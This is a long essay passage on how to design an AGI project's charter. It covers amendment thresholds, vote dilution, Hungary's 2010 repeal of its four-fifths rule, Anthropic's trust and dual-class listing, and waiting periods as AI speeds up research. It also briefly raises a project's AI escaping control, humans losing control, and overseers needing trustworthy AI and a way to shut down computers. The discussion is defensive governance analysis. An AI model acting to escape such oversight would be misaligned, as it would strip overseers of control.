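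Ely's two malfunctions suggest which means of correction a charter should protect. To stop leaders from blocking the channels of change, it would protect regular elections to the board, outside audits, and the independence of the court. It should also protect membership. Under the draft treaty, a two-thirds vote can exclude a would-be member and decides whether a country is in good standing, so a dominant bloc could shape the body that judges it.

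Ely describes a way to protect minorities without listing what each person is owed. Under Article IV of the Constitution, an American state doesn't have to give visitors from other states any particular benefit, but it must generally give them whatever it gives its own residents. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). It struck down Maryland's tax on banks that the state had not chartered, but said that the Bank of the United States could still be charged property tax along with everybody else, since voters who pay a tax themselves have a reason to keep it tolerable.

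An AGI charter could forbid the project to use its AI on foreigners in any way that it may not use it on citizens of its member states. Founders wouldn't need to predict future forms of surveillance or persuasion, and a court would only need to compare how the project treats the two groups. The rule fails if leaders can escape the shared burden. For example, equal prices don't restrain leaders who own the company that collects them.

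A simple calculation helps to decide which clauses belong on the short list. Suppose the founders think there is a 10% chance that a clause is mistaken. If it is, later leaders will try to remove it 90% of the time. If it is sound, they will try to remove it only because it is in their way, with probability *t*. The chance that an attempt to remove the clause would correct a real mistake is then

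0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.9 × *t*)

Leaders may have little selfish reason to interfere with a clause on how to divide research money among diseases. If *t* is 5% for that clause, two out of three attempts to change it would be corrections, and entrenchment would mostly do harm. For a ban on personally loyal AI, *t* might be 50%, and only one attempt in six would be a correction. The founders were equally confident in both clauses, so the difference comes entirely from the leaders' temptation to interfere.

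One in six is still too many to ignore. Leaders who want to lift the ban may have found a case that the founders missed, such as a small country that can't defend itself without an AI that answers to it alone. The members therefore need a way to make an exception, and the leadership that would benefit from it should have no vote on it.

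## How hard should the charter be to amend?

Founders who let later members amend the charter have to decide how many votes an amendment needs and who may cast them. A low threshold lets the leadership rewrite the rules that restrain it, while a high one lets a few people keep a bad rule in place after everyone else has recognised the mistake. In Hungary and at Anthropic, though, who could vote and who could change the threshold have mattered at least as much as the threshold itself.

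### What a threshold does

Raising the share of votes needed to amend the charter lets smaller groups block a change. If an amendment needs 75% of the votes, a holder with slightly more than 25% can stop it, and at 85% slightly more than 15% is enough. The groups that gain this veto may not be the ones the founders wanted to protect. At the 85% threshold, a chip supplier with 16% of the votes could hold up an urgent safety amendment until the project agreed to buy more chips.

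Leaders can also buy votes, sometimes cheaply. Suppose the leadership has 50 of 100 votes and wants to repeal a rule, which takes 75 votes. Ten outsiders have five votes each, and each would lose 10 if the rule were repealed. The leadership offers 3 to each of the first five who agree. An outsider who expects the repeal to fail gains 3 by agreeing, and one who expects it to pass anyway loses 7 instead of 10. Only an outsider who expects to cast the deciding vote has a reason to refuse. The leadership may therefore pay 15 for a repeal that costs the outsiders 100 in total.

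This trick works because the leadership can choose whichever five voters are cheapest to buy. It can't do so if the charter requires the consent of a particular body, and it will struggle to buy that body's consent if the members are barred from taking money from the project.

Leaders who control the issue of new votes may not need to persuade anyone. If they have 50 of 100 votes and issue 100 new ones to an ally, they and the ally have 150 of 200, which is 75%. In general, a group with a share *s* of the votes reaches a threshold *T* if its allies receive

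(*T* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *T*)

new votes for every existing one.

| Threshold | Share that can block a change | New votes per existing vote that lift a 50% group to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | Just over 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Three-quarters | Just over 25% | 1 |
| Four-fifths | Just over 20% | 1.5 |
| 85% | Just over 15% | 2.33 |

A high amendment threshold is therefore little use unless the charter also controls the creation of new votes. Founders could require the same supermajority for creating votes as for amending the charter. They could also require separate majorities of investors, staff and partner governments to approve a change, because extra votes for one group would not affect the count in the others.

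### Hungary's four-fifths rule

Hungary's parliament could amend the country's constitution by a two-thirds vote. In 1995 a governing coalition with 72% of the seats added a rule that four-fifths of the members had to approve the procedure for preparing a new constitution. The rule limited the coalition, which could otherwise have written the new constitution alone. But the coalition did not protect the rule itself, so a two-thirds vote could still delete it.

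In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament with about 53% of the party-list vote. They had the 258 seats needed for a two-thirds majority but not the 309 needed for four-fifths. In July they used their two-thirds majority to delete the four-fifths rule. In April 2011 they passed a new constitution by 262 votes to 44, while much of the opposition stayed away.

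The remedy is double entrenchment, which means protecting the amendment rule as strongly as the clauses it guards. A single clause can do this if it also covers itself, as section 7A did in New South Wales. If Hungary's four-fifths rule had covered itself, Orbán's majority would have been 46 votes short of repealing it in 2010. But the rule applied only to preparing a new constitution, so a two-thirds majority could still have amended the old one article by article until little of it was left. A charter should therefore apply the higher threshold to any change in the protected clauses, whether by amendment or by adopting a new charter.

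The new constitution also required a two-thirds vote to change many important laws, including those on elections, courts and pensions. Fidesz could pass such laws alone, but a later government with an ordinary majority could not repeal them. The rule met Rappaport and McGinnis's test of symmetry, but the two-thirds majority was poor evidence of broad agreement, because the electoral system had turned 53% of the vote into 68% of the seats. Share classes with unequal votes can have the same effect in a company.

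### Two-thirds of which votes?

The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's note, has a similar weakness. The United States, with 52% of the equity, could amend the treaty alone if companies, which get no votes, bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points for sale. That would leave at most 78% of the equity with votes, and 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. Forethought's note does not include this calculation. It assumes that equity without votes is excluded from the total, as the treaty's phrase "vote share" suggests, and that countries in good standing have votes for their 10%.

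| Who has votes | US share of the vote |
| --- | --- |
| Countries buy the whole 23%, so all equity votes | 52 ÷ 100 = 52% |
| Companies buy half of the 23% | 52 ÷ 88.5 = 58.8% |
| Companies buy the whole 23% | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% |
| Companies buy the whole 23%, and countries in good standing have no votes either | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% |

The last row reflects a reasonable reading of the draft, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and countries in good standing need not be members. On that reading, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies had bought 12 points.

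The United States might have a two-thirds majority even before companies buy equity. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and if unsold equity has no votes, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes. Because a two-thirds vote can also exclude a country that wants to join, the United States could then stay above two-thirds by turning away buyers whose votes would take it below.

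If equity without votes stayed in the total instead, the United States would have 52% and need another 14.7 percentage points, almost all of the other founders' 15%. Whether one country could rewrite the treaty therefore depends on a definition that the draft leaves out. In every case the United States could block any amendment, since the others together would have at most 48%.

Requiring the consent of six of the nine founders would avoid the problem. The main text of Forethought's note requires this for major decisions, but the draft treaty omits it. Under this rule, the United States would have to win over five of the other eight founders. Any four of them could block it, and no sale of equity could change that, because the rule counts countries. If the eight had equal stakes, those four would hold 7.5% of the equity between them. The draft treaty lists amendments among the major decisions,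 but the main text's examples do not include them. A final treaty would need the main text's consent rule and the draft's list, and it would have to apply the consent rule to amendments of the rule itself.

### How Anthropic designed its trust

Anthropic has had to settle these questions for a working company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that stockholders alone can elect, remove and sue an ordinary company's directors, while members of the public whom the company's AI might harm cannot. Anthropic therefore gave its five-member trust a special class of shares, Class T, that elects some of the directors.

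The trust's power was to grow in stages, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the plan. The trust would first choose one of the five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It said that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that the delay would give it time to correct an experimental structure.

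The company had to make the trust hard to undo and still fixable if the design was wrong. According to Morley and colleagues, there were three ways to make a major change to the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the directors.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees.

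The second route presumably closed because the trustees would otherwise have been seeking consent from a board they had mostly chosen. Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". It required a supermajority that rose over time. The company reasoned that it would need to experiment less as it gained experience, and that the stakes would be higher. Rising thresholds can also limit emergency powers, as a later section discusses.

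Neither account included the numbers. They became public when AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, obtained the company's certificate from the State of Delaware. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, amending the certificate's provisions on the trust required winning one of two votes, neither of which counted the trust's own shares.

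| Vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each group separately | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock from 2021, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other preferred |
| All votes together | 75% | 85% |

The rise depended on money as well as time. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition, under which the trust's final stage began on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The final stage began in November 2024, and the higher thresholds took effect a year later. Linking the date to fundraising was sensible because the company raised the money well before 2027, and a company that can raise billions is probably building more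 powerful AI.

The 85% figure overstates the protection, because opponents of the trust could choose the easier of the two votes. Suppose the founders had 30% of the votes, the Series A investors 10% and the other preferred holders 60%. Winning each group separately would take 22.5%, 5% and 45% of all votes, or 72.5% in total. In this example, founders who voted together could block either vote, so the investors could not have overridden the trust without some founders' support.

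The same certificate required at least 75% of the board, or four of five directors, to approve such an amendment. Once the trust had chosen three directors, its opponents would have needed at least two of them to agree. This is a strong protection as long as the trust fills its seats with people who share its purpose.

The trust was slow to fill its board seats. It was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but the company did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps until May 2024. From November 2024 the trust had the right to choose three of five directors, and by 2026 it had four seats on a board of seven. It appointed Vas Narasimhan in April 2026, but Kreps resigned in May, so the trust had all four directors in place for a few weeks at most before it lost its working majority. loops reported in October that the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the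 trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

### Could stockholders overrule the trust?

Before the certificate came to light, AI Lab Watch argued that the trust might be powerless. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to reach the unpublished supermajority. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked, knowing that stockholders could remove them. AI Lab Watch also took Anthropic's silence about the details as evidence that they were weak.

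The certificate resolved only part of this criticism. AI Lab Watch found no major problems in it and called this mildly good news, and its author later tentatively called the thresholds reasonable. But the trust also operates under a separate trust agreement, which the public could not read. Morley and colleagues say that all the documents use the same amendment procedures, so the agreement's thresholds may have matched the certificate's. Those thresholds became more important in 2026, when loops found nothing in the September version of the certificate that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

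Supporters of the override agree that it would restrain the trustees, and approve of it for that reason. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about companies that gave a group of guardians power to overrule investors for the sake of a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that it could not easily remove. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner the permanent right to sell in Israel.

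Fried thinks Anthropic's arrangement is better because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. He expects the trustees to push the company in their direction but to back off if investors strongly object. He adds that the override is untested and that seeking the trust's agreement could slow the company.

Fried's argument is persuasive about ordinary disputes. Guardians who overreach can lose their power, as the Ben & Jerry's board did, and investors are less likely to fund a company whose guardians nobody can remove. But Anthropic said in 2023 that it created the trust for extreme events, such as a choice between testing a dangerous model properly and being first to market. Investors might lose a lot of money if the trust insisted on delay, so trustees who back off whenever investors strongly object would back off in the cases the trust was created for.

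A guardian can still be removable. The founders of a future project could give the override to people who would not profit from using it, such as several governments, or make stockholders wait for a second vote. They could also publish the terms, because trustees who don't know how many votes it would take to remove them may be more timid than they need to be, and outsiders can't tell whether they are being too timid.

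### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. Before that, the company asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock that would give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The new structure separates the right to profits from the right to vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five share classes.

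| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

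Only Classes A and N have a claim on profits. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the founders' share elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. One of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, which matters because the trust has a majority of only one seat.

The founders' special share keeps 50.1% of the general vote even if the company issues new shares or the founders give away most of their own stock. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains that if most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. While all seven founders remain, four must agree to direct it. The share lapses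 only when fewer than three have remained for 90 days, so two of the last three founders could direct a majority of the general vote.

The listing also changed who could overrule the trust. Before that, according to Fried, investors held that power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Even if public shareholders all vote together, they can't reach a majority of the general vote without the founders' share.

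This change has some merit. Founders who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity have less to gain from a rushed product than an investment fund does. Employees can see what the company is doing, and their separate vote prevents the founders from acting alone. The vote also gives staff a formal role in protecting the charter, whereas under Weingast's theory they would have to organise a strike.

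However, the trust is meant to help hold the leadership to account, and two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president. People whom the trust should be checking now hold half of the override. The company also decides whom it employs, and therefore who has Class E stock. If AI did most of the work, the remaining staff might be few, well paid and loyal to the founders, and their consent would be much easier to get. A fixed class of outside members would not shrink as the staff did.

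The founders also have some influence over who becomes a trustee. The trustees choose their own successors, who serve renewable one-year terms, but they must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026.

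Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports this view. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded an organisation to research how to make AI do what people intend. By October 2026 the members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be excellent judges of a chief executive's conduct, but they would probably rely on others to tell them whether a model was safe.

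Anthropic's filing also provides for the founders' departure. Once their share lapses, according to KSL, the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. A buyer who won the general vote would then need up to three annual elections to fill all the seats that vote controls. Companies once used such staggered boards to resist takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned them because yearly elections make directors more responsive to shareholders. The delay would give the trust time to react to a hostile buyer, but it would also protect a bad director.

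The electorate could change as well. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the stock and Google's at 13.4%, all of it nonvoting. Class N shares generally turn into Class A when their owners sell them to unaffiliated buyers, so sales by these two companies could give votes to as much as 28% of the company's stock. While the founders' share exists, such sales would only change how the public divides its 49.9% of the vote, but afterwards they could decide elections.

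The trust's share has no expiry date, so on paper the trust will outlast the founders' control. The filing also covers the possibility that Class T disappears or passes to someone outside the trust. In that case, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but nobody with a duty to that purpose would choose most of the directors.

These changes complicate the idea that founders accept limits while they need money. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, according to Zinner, and its founders came out of it with more voting power. Investors who badly want shares have little power to demand checks on the people selling them, so outsiders' bargaining power can fade long before a project builds AGI.

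### How many consents are enough?

Adding more and more required approvals is a poor way to make a charter safe. Suppose an amendment needs the approval of several independent bodies, and each approves 90% of good amendments and 30% of bad ones.

| Bodies that must agree | Good amendments that pass | Bad amendments that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

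Requiring three bodies to approve an amendment instead of one blocks another 17 of every hundred good amendments and another 27 of every hundred bad ones. Requiring five instead of three blocks another 14 good ones per hundred, but only two or three more bad ones. On these figures, three is about right for a clause the leadership would be tempted to change, such as the rule on who can dismiss the head of the project. For a technical clause, such as a computing threshold, one is probably enough.

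The calculation is too optimistic if the same pressure works on every body that must consent to an amendment. Investors, staff and allied governments might all give way to a project that controlled the most advanced AI and could offer each of them a share of the gains. Founders should therefore choose bodies that depend on the project as little as possible, and in different ways. Requiring consent from three investment funds is closer to requiring one consent than three. A better set might be a foreign government, a court-appointed trustee and an elected assembly of staff, because the leadership would need a different inducement for each.

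## Do waiting periods still protect when AI speeds up decisions?

Consent from several independent bodies offers little protection if the leadership can push an amendment through before any of them has understood it. A waiting period guards against this, and founders give up little by adopting one, because it takes no power away from anybody permanently. But it works only if the people who might object can act while the leadership still has to listen to them, and fast progress in AI could leave them too little time.

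### What a delay does

A delay gives opponents notice of a change and time to look for allies, which raises the chance that others act together (*p* in the compliance condition). It also gives a frightened majority time to calm down. If the US Constitution had required a six-month wait before Congress voted on an amendment, the Civil War would have begun before the House could pass the Corwin Amendment.

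A long enough waiting period can also include an election. Sweden's parliament changes the constitution by passing the same text twice, by simple majority, with a general election in between. Proposals must normally reach parliament at least nine months before that election, though the constitution committee can waive this by a five-sixths vote. In 2022 parliament approved an amendment allowing limits on the freedom of association of groups that engage in or support terrorism. It voted once before the September election and again in November, and the change took effect in January 2023.

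A bare majority is enough both times, so nearly all the protection comes from the election, when voters can remove the amendment's supporters before the second vote. An AGI project could copy the rule by requiring the project's members to elect a board between the first vote and the second. This would give little protection if the leadership controlled who got elected.

Under the Parliament Acts, Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and bills on tax and spending for a month. Governments have used the Acts to pass only seven laws since 1911. Perhaps the threat of losing a year usually produces a compromise, or the unelected Lords usually give way.

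Delay helps whoever opposes a change, including people who are prepared to fight. The original two-year delay had its largest effect on the bill for Irish self-government, introduced in April 1912. While the Lords held it up, nearly half a million people in Ulster signed pledges against it, and its opponents formed a militia of about 100,000 men and smuggled in some 25,000 rifles. The bill became law in September 1914, but Parliament suspended it because of the war with Germany, and it never came into force.

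### When a delay is long enough, and short enough

Whether a waiting period protects a charter depends on three lengths of time, all counted from the day the leadership proposes a change:

- *R* is the response time, which the overseers need to notice the proposal, understand it and decide.
- *D* is the delay that the charter requires before the vote.
- *G* is the time until the leadership could ignore a refusal.

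The delay protects if

*R* ≤ *D* ≤ *G*

The overseers vote before they are ready if *D* is shorter than *R*, and too late for their refusal to matter if *D* is longer than *G*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseers need 60 days, the charter sets a delay of 90, and the leadership would need *G* = 240 days to get far enough ahead to ignore them. The rule works with time to spare. Now suppose that AI progress speeds up and *G* shrinks in proportion, while the overseers still need 60 days.

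| Speed of progress | *G* in days | Delays that would work | Does the 90-day rule work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As before | 240 | 60 to 240 days | Yes |
| Twice as fast | 120 | 60 to 120 days | Yes |
| Three times as fast | 80 | 60 to 80 days | No |
| Seven times as fast | 34 | None | No |

A delay of some length can work as long as the speed-up is no more than *G* ÷ *R*, which is 4 here. Beyond that, no calendar delay helps. The 90-day rule fails sooner, at a speed-up of about 2.7, because the founders set the number when progress was slower. If the charter lets the overseers vote as soon as they are ready, the 90 days bind only the leadership, and the rule works up to a fourfold speed-up.

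Sweden's nine-month wait and the House of Lords' one-year delay would be too long for an AGI project even if AI did not speed up decisions. They suit countries where a prime minister could not become powerful enough within a year to ignore parliament.

The condition is also optimistic because leaders choose when to propose a change. Those who expect a refusal can wait until *G* is down to a few weeks. A waiting period therefore protects best against changes that leaders want early, such as issuing new voting shares. If the project keeps advancing after a refusal on day 90, its leaders can ignore that refusal on day 240, so the overseers have to use the time in between to replace the leaders or pause the project.

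### How fast AI research is speeding up

Evidence from 2026 roughly matches the twofold and sevenfold speed-ups in the illustration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

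Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. With the invented numbers above, a 90-day rule would still protect at the central estimate but not at the top of the range.

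The larger figure comes from the pretraining losses of 13 models, which OpenAI published in November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that since February 2026 the loss had been falling about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025.

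A sevenfold change in the slope of a loss curve doesn't mean that a company gains power seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and nobody knows how a given fall in loss translates into the ability to defy a board. *G* also depends on things that AI research does not speed up directly, such as whether the project can build its own chip factories, so even Anthropic's doubling might not cut *G* in half.

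Sceptics also doubt that either speed-up will continue. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic's doubling could be the same one-off gain arriving later.

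If the gain is one-off, a charter's founders can measure the new pace and choose a delay to fit. But if AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, *G* shrinks during the wait. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Founders can't tell yet which case they are in, so relying on a calendar delay alone would be rash.

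METR's work is also evidence about *R*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. METR had unusually good access and Anthropic's cooperation, and a board fighting its own leadership may have neither.

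### What Anthropic's delays buy

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. As an experiment, it will also keep each model that advances the frontier out of research on improving future models for the model's first 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer version of this second wait at all frontier companies, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

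Both delays slow the growth of the project's capability and do not apply to amendments, so in the condition they lengthen *G* but do not change *D*. They are also voluntary, and the company can cancel either one, although Amodei hopes to formalise them.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model suggests that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while the training run waits. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60–90-day wait would postpone them by about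 two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results, with a 14-day wait delaying superintelligence by 37 days. During a wait, researchers can keep using the best model that has already finished its own, which is only slightly behind the newest one. These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped pacing might add.

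All these figures are medians from one speculative model, but they can be compared with the illustration. At seven times the speed, the overseers there needed 60 days and had 34, so they were 26 days short. If the delays added as many days to *G* as they add to the model's milestones, a six-week training delay would leave the overseers more than three weeks short, and a 14-day wait would barely close the gap.

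Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a delay holds the company back. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. As a partial answer, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a short digital fingerprint of each model with an auditor, and that nobody use the model inside the company, except for safety tests, until a set number of days later. An amendment rule could similarly start the clock when the leadership files the exact text with an outside body, so that nobody could backdate a proposal or alter it during the wait.

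### Making a wait work at higher speeds

Counting the waiting period in units such as model generations instead of days makes matters worse if the wait delays the vote, because the wait shrinks as progress speeds up. Suppose a project trains a new generation every 180 days, an amendment must wait half a generation before the vote, and overseers need 60 days. At the original speed, they get 90 days. If progress doubles in speed, they get 45, which is too few, although a fixed 90-day wait would still have worked. At seven times the original speed, they get 13.

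Capability steps are more useful as a limit on the project during the wait. The charter could bar the project from training or using any model more capable than those it already has, from the day the leadership proposes an amendment until the overseers vote. *G* would then shrink much more slowly, and the leadership would lose research time with each proposal, which should discourage frivolous ones.

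Capability is hard to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that developers could game the measure, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. Computing power is easier to measure, but better algorithms get more out of each chip. A freeze that lasts only for one vote can be cruder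 than a permanent limit, so a cap on computing power for research, which Lifland favours, might be good enough.

A default of "no change" is simpler. Under the Parliament Acts, a bill that has waited long enough becomes law without the Lords, so inaction by the Lords has the same effect as consent. In Sweden, an amendment fails unless the new parliament votes for it. If a charter follows Sweden and overseers need 60 days but get 34, the proposal lapses. *R* therefore no longer has to fit within *D*. This default doesn't help with *G*, because leaders who can ignore a refusal can also ignore the lapse of a proposal.

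AI could shorten *R* as well. Suppose the overseers spend 30 of their 60 days on reading and analysis and 30 on consulting governments and voting. If AI made the reading and analysis ten times faster, the total would fall to 33 days, one day under the limit at seven times the speed. Any further gain would have to come from the consulting and voting, where AI helps less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Founders could shorten the consulting and voting in advance by having each government appoint a delegate who can vote without asking it for instructions.

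The overseers also need an AI they can trust. The leadership may have shaped the advice of an AI supplied by the project, while a rival's AI may miss a trick that the project's better model put into the text. The charter could give the overseers their own copy of the project's best model, running on computers the leadership can't access. The overseers would also have to check how the project trained it.

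Overseers who are short of time benefit most from standing authority to halt, because deciding to halt takes much less deliberation than judging an amendment. Overseers who need 60 days to judge an amendment might need only one day to stop all training until they decide. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block frontier training and the use of new models inside companies if they pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees but expects contested judgment calls under any procedure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier deliberately. A charter can grant the authority to halt today, but founders still have to make sure that somebody is able to shut down the computers.

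### When waiting is the danger

Delay can do harm. A waiting period keeps a faulty charter rule in force, even if it is a security rule that leaves the model weights exposed. Delay may also help rivals. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days, that delay would use up between a third and two thirds of the lead, unless China slowed down too.

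Critics of Anthropic draw the opposite conclusion from the same race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so calls for an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any opportunity to delay, whatever its competitors do. He estimates that with six more generations of models before humans lose control, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

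Progress can also build up during a delay. annawang opposes making developers wait before training their next model, because better algorithms would accumulate and then take effect all at once. If gw is right about OpenAI, this has already happened once by accident. For a charter, a jump right after the wait would be worse than steady progress, because *G* could collapse before the overseers had planned for it.

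These are good reasons to keep waits short for routine changes and to allow a narrow exception for emergencies. annawang's version lets the auditor release one named model early, only to deal with a specific incident, and another body then has to confirm or revoke the decision. But these reasons don't justify letting a leadership loosen its own restraints quickly. A useful amendment usually loses only some of its value if it arrives 90 days late, whereas a bad one may be impossible to undo once the leadership has what it wants.

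An emergency stop is different, because the harm comes from being slow to act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project loses 1 unit for each day it is halted, and that its newest model has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 5,000 units if it runs for another 30 days. Halting for 30 days loses 30 units, while waiting 30 days before halting loses 100 on average. Halting at once is better whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.6%. The same charter should therefore require a long wait to remove a limit but no wait to stop a training run.

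Lifting an emergency stop should require the consent of the people who ordered it, or the leadership would lift it right away. But a faction could abuse a rule that lets it act instantly in one direction, just as it could lower a cap on votes to hurt a rival. The safest emergency stop halts machines and gives no one new authority, so the people who order it gain only time.

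## How should emergency powers and special duties start and end?

Some crises would require more than an emergency stop, which gives nobody new authority. If spies copied the project's best model, halting the data centres would not affect the copy. The leadership might need to close staff accounts at once, search employees' laptops, and use an unreleased model to defend the networks the thieves could attack next. After a rival's breakthrough, it might want to spend a year's budget in a month and skip a waiting period. If one of the project's AIs escaped control, somebody might have to order partner companies to disconnect machines the project doesn't own.

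If a charter omits emergency powers, leaders will probably improvise them, with no rule for when to stop. But emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, partly because the danger is seldom clearly over. Stolen model weights can't be taken back, for example, and there is usually another rival. The people who decide whether the danger has passed are often the ones holding the powers. They will be blamed if they give up a power just before a disaster, but usually not if they keep it a year too long.

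A sunset clause is the obvious way to end emergency powers, but it is only useful if the people who vote on renewal can refuse. Hitler's Enabling Act had a sunset clause and was due to lapse in April 1937, but a Reichstag with no opposition renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

### Emergencies that outlive their causes

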